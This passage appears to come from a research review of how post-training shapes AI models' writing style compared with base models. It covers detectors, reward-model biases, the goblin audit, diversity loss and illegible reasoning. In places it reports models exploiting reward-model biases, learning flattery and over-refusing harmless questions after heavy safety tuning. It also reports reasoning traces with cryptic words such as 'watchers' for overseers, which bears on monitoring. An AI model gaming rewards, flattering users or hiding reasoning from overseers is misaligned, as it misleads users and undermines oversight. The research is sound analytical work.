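The order is the same in every domain. It also holds for matches of ten words or more. In fiction, these longer matches cover 68 per cent of the words in the human continuations, 26 per cent in the base model's and 12 per cent in the tuned model's.

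The human scores are probably too high. The collection includes the website that supplied the college essays and the forum that supplied the stories, so some human texts may have matched copies of themselves. Opinion pieces had no such close source, and the gaps are smallest for them. The comparison between base and tuned models is fairer, although a base model can also raise its score by reproducing memorised passages.

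A low score means that the writing contains fewer and shorter strings that people had already written, not that it is worse. Assistants score low even though readers find them formulaic, because before 2023 their formulas were less common on the web than the ordinary phrases that people and base models use.

### What AI-text detectors measure

The second measure comes from AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a model wrote a text. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT measure how predictable the text is to other language models. RAIDAR has a model rewrite the text and measures how much the text changes. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial services that return a score, and Anand and colleagues counted a text as flagged if its score was above 0.5.

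Pangram flagged 98.5 per cent of the tuned models' continuations as AI-written and 9.2 per cent of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5 per cent and 2.9 per cent respectively. The researchers had first filtered out base continuations that broke down into repetition or nonsense, which might otherwise have escaped detection just because they didn't read like an assistant's polished prose. Six of the seven detectors flagged tuned text more often than base text. The exception, Fast-DetectGPT, also had a high rate of false alarms on human text.

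A perfect detector of machine authorship would have flagged both sets of continuations, since a machine wrote both. Pangram and GPTZero instead respond mainly to something that distinguishes tuned models from base models. Detectors are therefore useful for studying style, but their results don't prove who wrote a text.

The detectors vary in quality. In a separate test of distinguishing tuned models' text from people's, Pangram was right 98.2 per cent of the time and RAIDAR 54.2 per cent, which is barely better than chance. Pangram's accuracy was only 60 per cent on scientific abstracts. The unweighted average of its scores in the five domains is 91.5 per cent, so the abstracts must have counted for less in the overall figure. Two other detectors also scored exactly 60 per cent on the abstracts, which may mean that the test included very few of them.

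Even an accurate detector doesn't show which markers led to its result. A rate of 98.5 per cent is also too close to the maximum to show whether one tuned model has a much stronger style than another. A low score is ambiguous too, because the makers of commercial detectors presumably train them largely on assistants' text, which is what their customers want to catch. A base model's text may go undetected because it resembles human writing, or because it differs from both human and assistant writing in a way the detector wasn't trained to recognise. The overlap densities give some support to the first explanation, as base text is closer than tuned text to what people have written. Anand and colleagues also found that removing one direction from the tuned models' activations lowered detection for most of them.

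### The prompt as a rival explanation

In all three studies, the two versions of a model received somewhat different prompts. Given a passage with no instruction, a tuned model may summarise it, rate it or answer a question in it. Milička and colleagues therefore told the tuned models to continue the text in the same style, and gave the base models only the text. Some assistant habits got into the data even with an instruction. The tuned Llama models studied by Reinhart and colleagues overused the word "continuation" because they sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text".

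The prompts for the base and tuned models differ more in the experiment by Anand and colleagues. The base model received a short label, such as "The following is a short story", and the first 75 to 100 tokens of the human text. The tuned model received a chat message asking it to write a story, essay or article on a stated subject and to begin with the text's first 50 tokens. The chat template, the explicit instruction and the shorter sample of human prose could each push the tuned model towards the assistant's register.

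The researchers reran the test with three pairs of models and gave both versions the same raw text. The tuned versions still had higher detection rates than their base versions:

| Model pair | Increase in detection rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.9 |

For comparison, Pangram's average gap in the main experiment was 89 points. If the gap was similar for each pair, the prompt format explains almost none of it for Gemma but may explain more than half of it for Qwen. The control also has a weakness, because tuned models write noticeably worse when given raw text, which could raise or lower a detector's score. Even so, the prompt format alone can't explain the result.

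The prompt also affects style. Milička and colleagues ran the same tuned model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a brief instruction and with the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the brief instruction. Part of ChatGPT's familiar style may therefore come from a system prompt that users don't see.

Researchers can avoid the prompt problem by testing how well models predict existing text instead of having them write new text. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared base and tuned models this way on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, papers and encyclopaedia articles. It measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words.

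| Model | Base, 7B | Tuned, 7B | Base, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 9.8 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Post-training made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the decline was about three to four times as large as the improvement from nearly doubling the model's size. The tuned models did better on some features of dialogue, which suggests that post-training moved them from the general mix of web text towards conversation. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The result is about the probabilities the models assign to text, and it doesn't show which stylistic markers a tuned model would produce when it writes.

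None of these comparisons shows which part of post-training causes the shift. As Anand and colleagues point out, a base model and its released tuned version differ in example replies, preference training, safety policies and formatting conventions. A base model may write more like a person because it has had no safety tuning, or because it was never trained to lay out a helpful answer.

### Results that point the other way

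In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that post-training does not cause the assistant's style at all. Mahapatra counted 24 markers, including headers, bullet points, "delve into" and "in conclusion", in 1,000 texts from each model, then divided each marker's frequency by its frequency in a sample of pretraining data and averaged the 24 ratios.

| Model pair | Base average | Tuned average | p-value |
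|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if post-training had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of the four is close to that. Mahapatra concludes that post-training leaves these markers unchanged, and offers another explanation for their overuse. Pretraining data contain every kind of text, but people mostly ask assistants for expository prose, in which headers and "in conclusion" are common anyway. Even a model that had learned the web perfectly would therefore overuse them by this measure. A model is also likely to write more headers once it has written one.

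That explanation is reasonable, but the statistics don't support the stronger claim that post-training has no effect. The average rose in three of the four pairs, in one of them almost thirteenfold. A test that can't distinguish an increase that large from chance has very little power, so its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. Treating each pair as one observation wouldn't help, because even if all four averages had risen, a two-sided sign test would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

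The test is weak because a few extreme ratios dominate the averages. In the tuned OLMo model, the ratio for headers alone was about 2,097, more than four fifths of the total. Much of that ratio comes from the choice of baseline. Mahapatra compared OLMo with Dolma, its family's training corpus, but compared the other pairs with the Pile, another large collection. Headers were about 800 times rarer in the Dolma sample than in the Pile sample, so against the Pile the ratio would have been about 2.6. Neither the thirteenfold rise nor the high p-values are good evidence of whether post-training adds markers.

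The experiment also differs from the others in its prompts, which were 15 requests for essays, such as one for a detailed analysis of remote work, rather than human prose to continue. A base model may treat such a request as an item in a list of assignments. The Mistral pair consists of a base model from one release and a tuned model from an earlier one. The abstract is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. According to the abstract, instruction-tuned systems "systematically collapse" the variety of language, yet post-training makes no significant difference. Both statements can be true only if base models collapse it too, and the average for the two smallest base models, Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 1B, ranged from 1.1 to 8.1.

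A second contrary result concerns em dashes. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) suggests that models pick up the habit of using them in pretraining, from the many web pages written in markdown, a simple notation for headers, lists and bold text. Markdown uses dashes to mark boundaries, and an em dash can do a similar job within a sentence. Post-training, on this account, then strengthens or weakens the habit. To test this, Freeburg had both versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten everyday topics.

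In this comparison, post-training reduced two of the best-known markers of assistants' text. The base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the tuned model used none. Markdown formatting fell from 28 instances in the base model's text to 5 in the tuned model's.

The base model's em dash rate is based on only 4 em dashes in 8,186 words. If both versions used em dashes at the same rate, all 4 would appear in the base model's essays about 5 per cent of the time. The tuned model's rate of zero is more reliable, because two tuned Llama models produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words in another part of the study. The markdown counts are less stable, since the tuned version of the same model used 1.9 pieces of formatting per 1,000 words in that other part, compared with 0.5 here.

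Other developers' tuned models behave differently from Llama. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and GPT-5.4 used 1.4. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. Freeburg infers that OpenAI's and Anthropic's post-training amplified the habit. That may well be right, but Freeburg had no base versions of those companies' models and so observed only the case in which the habit disappeared.

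All three ways of measuring the effect of post-training include Llama 3.1 8B, but they give different results for it. Detectors flagged the tuned version far more often than the base version, even with identical prompts. After tuning, however, the model's average on Mahapatra's 24 markers fell slightly, and its em dashes disappeared. These results are compatible if post-training makes a model's writing more regular without making every marker more frequent. A model that writes in a narrower range of ways will use some constructions much more than people do and others much less.

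Leaving out a common feature can be just as unusual as overusing it. At the lowest rate among Freeburg's human essays, 40,000 words would contain about 13 em dashes, and at the average rate nearly 130, so zero is outside the human range. Someone using a checklist of overused words and punctuation would count zero as an improvement, but a detector could treat it as one more sign of a machine. In Reinhart's data, GPT-4o also differs from human writers in both directions, using participial clauses far more often and passives far less often.

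### Assistant text in pretraining data

All these comparisons assume that the base model was trained only on text written by people. That was nearly true of early models, but recent ones may also have been trained on text written by assistants. Milička and colleagues consider davinci-002 relatively free of such text, and compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it contains no fallout. They say nobody can rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on the output of other language models.

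Some developers add assistant text to pretraining data on purpose, as Olmo 3's developers did in midtraining. The rest comes from text collected from the web. If assistants now help to write most biomedical papers, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimate, a base model trained on those papers will learn the words assistants use especially often as ordinary scientific English.

A marker in a recent base model may therefore come from the post-training of a different model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B is a possible example. In Mahapatra's study, it used "delve into" at about 178 times the rate in the Pile, which dates from before ChatGPT. No marker in the tuned version had a ratio above 88, so the base model used the phrase at least twice as often as the tuned one. Assistant text in the pretraining data could explain the base model's high rate, but so could the essay prompts, since "delve into"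 suits an essay better than it suits most of the text in the Pile.

Contamination of this kind would make base models more like assistants and so shrink the measured gap. The large gaps that Anand and colleagues found would then, if anything, be underestimates. The lack of a gap in Mahapatra's Llama 3.1 pair becomes harder to interpret, because the base model may already have had the habits that post-training would otherwise have added. A base model could also learn refusal wording before any safety tuning, because assistants' apologies and disclaimers are on the web too.

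Base models' training data can't contain enough assistant text to dominate everything they write. Pangram flagged only 9.2 per cent of base continuations, and the model closest to human style in English was a Llama base model from 2024, not davinci-002. But the base models in those experiments were continuing human prose, the condition least likely to bring out an assistant's voice. Mahapatra and Freeburg gave base models instructions instead. A base model that has learned from both human and assistant text might write like a person when continuing a person's opening and more like an assistant when asked for an essay. Running one base model on both kinds of prompt, with davinci-002 as a control, would test this.

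## Which parts of post-training produce the markers

Comparisons of base and tuned models show that much of the assistant's style comes from post-training, but not which parts of post-training produce it. To separate the parts, researchers have examined the training signals and, for the few models whose intermediate versions are public, the text the model writes after each stage.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

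Preference tuning with a reward model has to balance two aims. The assistant should earn high scores, but it should also stay close to its starting point, because a model that drifts too far tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. For each prompt, training looks for the reply probabilities π that maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

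Here π₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the replies y that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of what the best π looks like. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the proof adds a constant λ to enforce this and sets the derivative for each reply to zero:

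R(y) − β × [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Since λ is the same for every reply, solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. Physicists call the result a Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

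Suppose that 2 per cent of the starting model's replies contain "it's worth noting", that these replies get 0.2 more reward than otherwise equal ones, and that β is 0.1. The odds of a reply containing the phrase then rise by a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, from 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 to 0.151. This means that about 13 per cent of replies (0.151 / 1.151) contain it.

A reward edge of 0.2 is small. Reward models usually convert a difference in score, d, into a probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). For d = 0.2, the probability is 0.55. Raters who chose the reply with the phrase 55 times out of 100 could therefore turn a phrase found in one reply in 50 into one found in about one in eight. If raters prefer the phrase with probability p, the odds are multiplied by

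(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Halving β to 0.05 squares the multiplier, and the phrase then appears in just over half of all replies.

The formula multiplies the starting model's existing probabilities. A phrase that the starting model uses once in 100,000 replies is still rare after a 7.4-fold increase, while one that it uses in half its replies rises to 88 per cent, a ratio of only 1.8. The same preference produces a higher ratio for a rare word than for a common one. Word counts in scientific papers have this pattern, with a much higher ratio for "underscores" than for the more common "enhance", although many other things could also produce it.

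Real training doesn't always reach this ideal result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward always pushes a model towards a few high-scoring outputs, and that the penalty only opposes this push. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is small and the reward is pass or fail, a network may be unable to represent the ideal spread of good replies, and training then tends to settle on a handful of them. Both effects would make a habit stronger than the formula implies.

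### The goblin audit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a marker traced to a reward. It describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

The first sign came in November 2025, when users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics and included creature words in the check because a safety researcher had noticed a few. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this alarming. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the increase was large enough that OpenAI investigated again.

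At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

The prompt could explain some of this by itself, so OpenAI examined the training. It compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

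That did not explain the goblins in ordinary responses, because the Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The formula above treats each prompt separately, so it predicts that replies to a prompt with no bonus for goblins will keep their original odds. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that raises the word's probability in one setting can raise it in others.

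OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which may have reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also suspiciously common, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about goblins, pigeons and several other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

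The audit shows that the word was concentrated in one personality, Nerdy, that the personality's reward tended to favour it, and that its use rose both with and without the personality's prompt. It is reasonable to infer that the reward caused the rise, but OpenAI doesn't describe training the same model with and without the reward. Mentions fell when the company retired Nerdy, but this removed the prompt as well, so the fall is weak evidence about the reward. The feedback loop has the weakest support. Goblins in the fine-tuning data make it possible, but nobody has measured how much they contributed to the rise.

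OpenAI also doesn't publish the size of the reward's edge, but it need not have been large. By the formula, a rare word becomes 2.75 times as common when its edge is about equal to β, since exp(1) is 2.72. "Goblin" is also easy to audit because it has few legitimate uses in a chat about software. An audit of "crucial" would have to separate the habit from thousands of sentences where the word is apt.

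### What human raters prefer

The goblins came from a reward for a deliberately odd personality. Many people suspect that raters are the source of the stock words ordinary assistants use. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this in two steps in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

Researchers first had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, and listed the words that the tuned version used more often. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The roughly 86-fold increase for "nuanced" is unreliable because 0.6 per million corresponds to only one or two uses in the base model's text.

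Juzek and Ward then had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They scored each version by its marker words, discarded any that contained notorious ones such as "realm", and selected 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring version and a low-scoring one of similar length. AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South, so they recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries there, 90 per cent of them in Africa. After they removed careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters chose the version with more marker words 52.4 per cent of the time.

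The paper reports this as highly significant, with p below 0.01. But that test assumes the ratings are independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. A second analysis, which accounts for this, also estimates the preference at 52.4 per cent. Its test statistic of 33.2 compares that estimate with 0 per cent, but indifference would be 50 per cent. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50 per cent (p ≈ 0.13). The preference may be real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

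The word "nuanced", which had increased more than any other, was an exception. Raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had become conspicuous enough to put people off, as "delve" has. If so, the raters of 2024 or 2025 are an imperfect stand-in for those whose choices shaped Llama. The word could also have come from the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning, which the experiment didn't examine.

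### What reward models add

A reward model can exaggerate the preferences it learns from raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied five traits: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one trait while keeping the rest the same. For example, a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise became a numbered list, or gained an opening that called the question insightful. Three people judged each pair of replies, with 100 pairs per trait.

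The tested models preferred the more structured reply 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 per cent. Averaged over all five traits, they disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4 per cent of cases. Four open reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 per cent of the time on lists, because people liked lists too. Assistants may therefore use bullet points because raters want them, while their jargon and vagueness seem to come more from errors in the reward model.

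Some developers use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering reply roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about 50 per cent. An assistant trained on such a judge's preferences could learn to flatter even if no human rater had rewarded flattery.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two replies used list formatting, raters chose that reply 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. The table shows the formula's results for these rates and Juzek and Ward's, with β set to 0.1 and a feature that initially appears in 2 per cent of replies.

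| Feature | How often raters chose the reply that had more of it (per cent) | Multiplier of the odds | New share of replies (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker words | 52.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Jargon | 54.4 | 5.8 | 11 |
| List formatting | 65.5 | about 600 | 93 |

These shares are only illustrative, because they assume that the reward model learns the preference exactly and that raters chose replies for the feature itself. A reply with a list, for example, may also have been more complete. But the shares show why a modest difference in raters' choices can have such a large effect, and why formatting might change more than vocabulary.

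To test whether the data caused the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated reply was the wrong choice. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, so changing the data reduced the bias but left most of it in place.

Earlier work had linked such biases to the assistants' own replies. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that much of the apparent improvement from preference tuning came from longer replies. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reported that both people and reward models favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that biased examples making up less than 1 per cent of the data could significantly bias a reward model. During later training, models exploited this bias because adding bold text is easier than giving a better answer.

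Raters may also prefer whatever sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this typicality bias and reports it in several sets of preference data. In one test of 6,874 pairs of replies, described in The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, raters tended to choose the reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the bias holds when both replies are equally correct and that collecting more preferences doesn't remove it.

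The effect on style follows from the formula. Suppose the reward includes a bonus for familiarity, α × log π₀(y). Then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R(y) / β)

where R(y) is now the rest of the reward. If α equals β, training squares the starting probabilities. Two equally good wordings that the starting model would use 60 and 40 per cent of the time end up at 69 and 31 per cent.

A bonus for familiarity could explain why an assistant repeats the same few openings and metaphors. But such a bonus makes rare words rarer, so it doesn't explain why Llama began using "nuanced", a word its base version hardly used in the same abstracts. Repetitiveness and unusual vocabulary may therefore have separate causes within preference tuning.

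### Variety lost at each stage

If a model gives much the same reply every time, any phrase in that reply becomes a marker of its style. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) sampled ten replies per prompt from four stages of the open model OLMo 2 7B and found that variety fell with supervised fine-tuning, again with DPO, and again with reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) tested which stage of post-training most reduces variety in fiction. They took 53 story ideas from Reddit, each with 50 human stories, and had OLMo models write 50 stories for each idea. Every prompt included the first 20 tokens of a human story so that the base model would write a story too. DPO reduced variety much more than supervised fine-tuning did, and reinforcement learning had little effect. The researchers concluded that training towards human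 preferences causes most of the loss of variety.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) reached a different conclusion with Olmo 3, which comes in several lines built from one base model. Think is a reasoning model whose fine-tuning data came from two other reasoning models. Instruct starts from Think's fine-tuned version and then learns from a broader set of replies, some written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the replies were in meaning. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

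| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened before preference tuning began. Instruct regained some variety from its broader examples, then lost it during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on the data at least as much as on the method. This fits the claim in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety. It also weakens the case against DPO, which may reduce variety the most only where earlier stages have left some to lose.

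Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's output. On a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37 per cent of the base model's variety at that stage alone, presumably because one method usually works best. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that such training reduced the variety of answers even to questions the model had never solved, so the effect of the reward spread beyond the cases that earned it, as it did with the goblins.

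A model's replies can become more alike in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. On story prompts, the average distance in meaning between Think's replies fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model's low wording score may be partly due to sampling, because Karouzos and colleagues used a lower temperature, and so less randomness, than its developers recommend. A language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, although the tuned models produced only about 2.6 distinct stories in 16 attempts at a prompt, compared with 6.9 for the base model. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won only about half its comparisons.

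None of these studies counted "crucial", em dashes or participial clauses after each stage. Their results suggest which stage narrows an assistant's answers to a few kinds, but the wording of those answers could come from a different stage.

### The chat template alone

Part of the narrowing depends on the prompt format. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five tuned models' responses to the same instructions with and without the chat template, leaving the weights unchanged. Asked 1,024 times for a random news headline, one model wrote almost entirely about science with the template, but covered sport, health, politics and other topics without it. Across nine tasks and five models, responses were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. Removing it doubled Llama 3 8B's variety score on one set of short stories, from 0.19 to 0.38.

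Replacing the template's special tokens with meaningless ones restored only a little of the lost variety, and so did replacing them with the plain words "user" and "assistant". Variety recovered fully only when nothing marked the text as a conversation. Telling the model to be creative while keeping the template usually helped less than removing the template.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also found that the template further reduced the variety of tuned models' stories. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time mostly called it a river or a weaver. Without the template, the metaphors included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

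Some of the added variety may come from worse answers. When Yun and colleagues had a reward model compare answers to 805 questions, the templated answers scored higher. But the markup itself doesn't make them good. A small Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same example replies without markup wrote varied text, and its answers beat those of the version trained and prompted with the template. The template seems to work as a cue to the assistant's register, so an unusual prompt that weakens the cue could loosen a model's style without affecting its safety tuning.

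### Training for correct answers

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. When a program sets the reward by checking only the final answer, the wording of the trace isn't directly rewarded. If assistants' markers come from rewards for pleasing prose, reasoning traces should have fewer of them, and may develop other oddities.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluated reasoning traces from 14 models. DeepSeek R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, but wrote their answers in coherent prose. Claude's traces were more legible. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was trained from, almost never wrote illegible text, which suggests that reinforcement learning was the cause. Illegible text was also more common late in a trace than at the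 start.

But the result for R1 weakened when *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the experiment with the same code and a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original. Some of the apparent effect of training may therefore have come from how the original host ran the model. The scores also depend on who or what is taken to be the reader, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that researchers define legibility inconsistently.

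The Decoder reports on a study that found "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often in the traces of OpenAI's reasoning models than in ordinary web text. Some such words had acquired fairly stable meanings. For example, "watchers" often stood for human overseers. Others changed meaning from one trace to the next and appeared in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

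Probably nobody rewarded "marinade" on purpose. One explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing, so a word that happens to occur in a few early successes can persist. The study of 14 models discusses this explanation and a simpler one, that unstable training damaged the models. But the strange text may also help models reach correct answers. Their accuracy fell sharply when they were given only the legible parts of their own traces. Across repeated attempts at the same question, though, illegible reasoning was no more successful than legible reasoning.

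The penalty for drifting would normally limit such habits, but Karouzos and colleagues note that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no such penalty. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* tested small reasoning models trained on mathematics under different settings. Several settings, especially those with a high sampling temperature, produced accurate answers alongside reasoning traces full of nonsensical tokens.

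Training for correct answers can give a model verbal tics, as can a reward for pleasing prose, though the tics it produces bear little resemblance to "delve" or a friendly closing offer. However, these comparisons are between whole models from different companies, and the experiment with varied settings didn't count the usual markers.

### The separate effect of safety data

Researchers could test whether safety data add anything to style beyond refusals and cautions by training two models that differ only in those data and comparing their answers to harmless questions. No published study appears to have done this and counted stylistic markers.

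The closest study is *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), which fine-tuned early Llama models on ordinary instructions with varying numbers of safety examples. More safety examples made the models less likely to follow unsafe instructions, and a modest number did no noticeable harm to their general abilities. Too many made the models treat harmless questions as dangerous. On one set of ordinary instructions, a reward model gave slightly higher scores to the replies of the model trained without safety examples. That might reflect a change in style, such as a stiffer tone, but less complete answers could also have lowered the other models' scores.

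*Safety Pretraining* (2025) moved safety training into pretraining and tested its components one at a time, measuring how often the model complied with harmful requests after further training on harmless mathematics. With unfiltered text, the rate was 38.8 per cent. Keeping only the safest text raised it to 43.8 per cent, whereas adding unsafe material rewritten in a careful, educational tone lowered it to 33.6 per cent. A model trained on a lot of careful, educational prose might well write more of it, but the ablations tested only safety.

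There is better evidence that safety training is tied to style. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned an already tuned Llama model on 10,000 instructions that asked for either lists or poems, plus 50 safety examples. Safety examples in other styles helped when the instructions asked for lists, but only those in the same style as the new data fully preserved the model's safety. What a model learns about refusing in one style may therefore carry over only partly to another. The study doesn't show the reverse, that safety examples change how a model writes lists or poems.

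Studies of overused words have mostly not examined which parts of post-training cause the overuse. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the tuned Llama had safety training that the base version lacked, but they disregard this difference because nothing is known to link safety training to overused vocabulary. It is reasonable to assume for now that there is no link, but their experiment doesn't test this.

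The goblin example suggests that a reward for one personality can change how a model writes without that personality, so a reward for caution on dangerous topics could also affect how it writes about harmless ones. Hedges such as "it's important to note" are the markers most likely to have spread this way, since they resemble the warnings that models learn from safety data. Safety data is a less obvious source of "tapestry" or groups of three, unless another assistant wrote the safety examples and its habits carried over.

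Researchers could run the missing experiment with an open model such as Olmo 3. They would train one copy of the base model on the full set of example replies, and a second copy on the same set with each refusal or warning replaced by a helpful reply to a harmless question, of similar length and by the same writer. If the refusals and warnings were removed without being replaced, the second model would see less assistant prose, and any drop in its markers could come from the missing text rather than the missing safety training.

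## Where tuned and base models differ within a reply

Counts over whole texts show how much post-training changes a model's style, but not where in a reply the changes occur. If safety tuning mainly affects a reply's first words and the rest of post-training affects the whole reply, a model could still write like an assistant after a bypass stops it from refusing.

### Comparing two models token by token

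To locate the changes, a researcher asks the tuned model a question and records its reply. The researcher gives the base model the question and the first part of that reply, and compares the probabilities the two models assign to every possible next token. The researcher then adds the reply's next token and repeats the comparison until the reply ends. The base model's probabilities show how it would have continued at each point, given what the tuned model had already written.

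The simplest measure is rank agreement, the share of positions where the tuned model's token is also the base model's most probable one. KL divergence, which limits drift during preference tuning, can also compare two sets of next-token probabilities. If p(v) is the tuned model's probability for token v and q(v) is the base model's, then at each position

KL = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is large when the tuned model favours tokens that the base model would rarely produce.

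Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the tuned model replies "Certainly! Paris". The probabilities below are invented, and the calculation treats all other tokens as a single alternative.

| Token | Tuned probability | Base probability | Rank in the base model | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 0.90 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.82 |
| ! | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Paris | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.02 |

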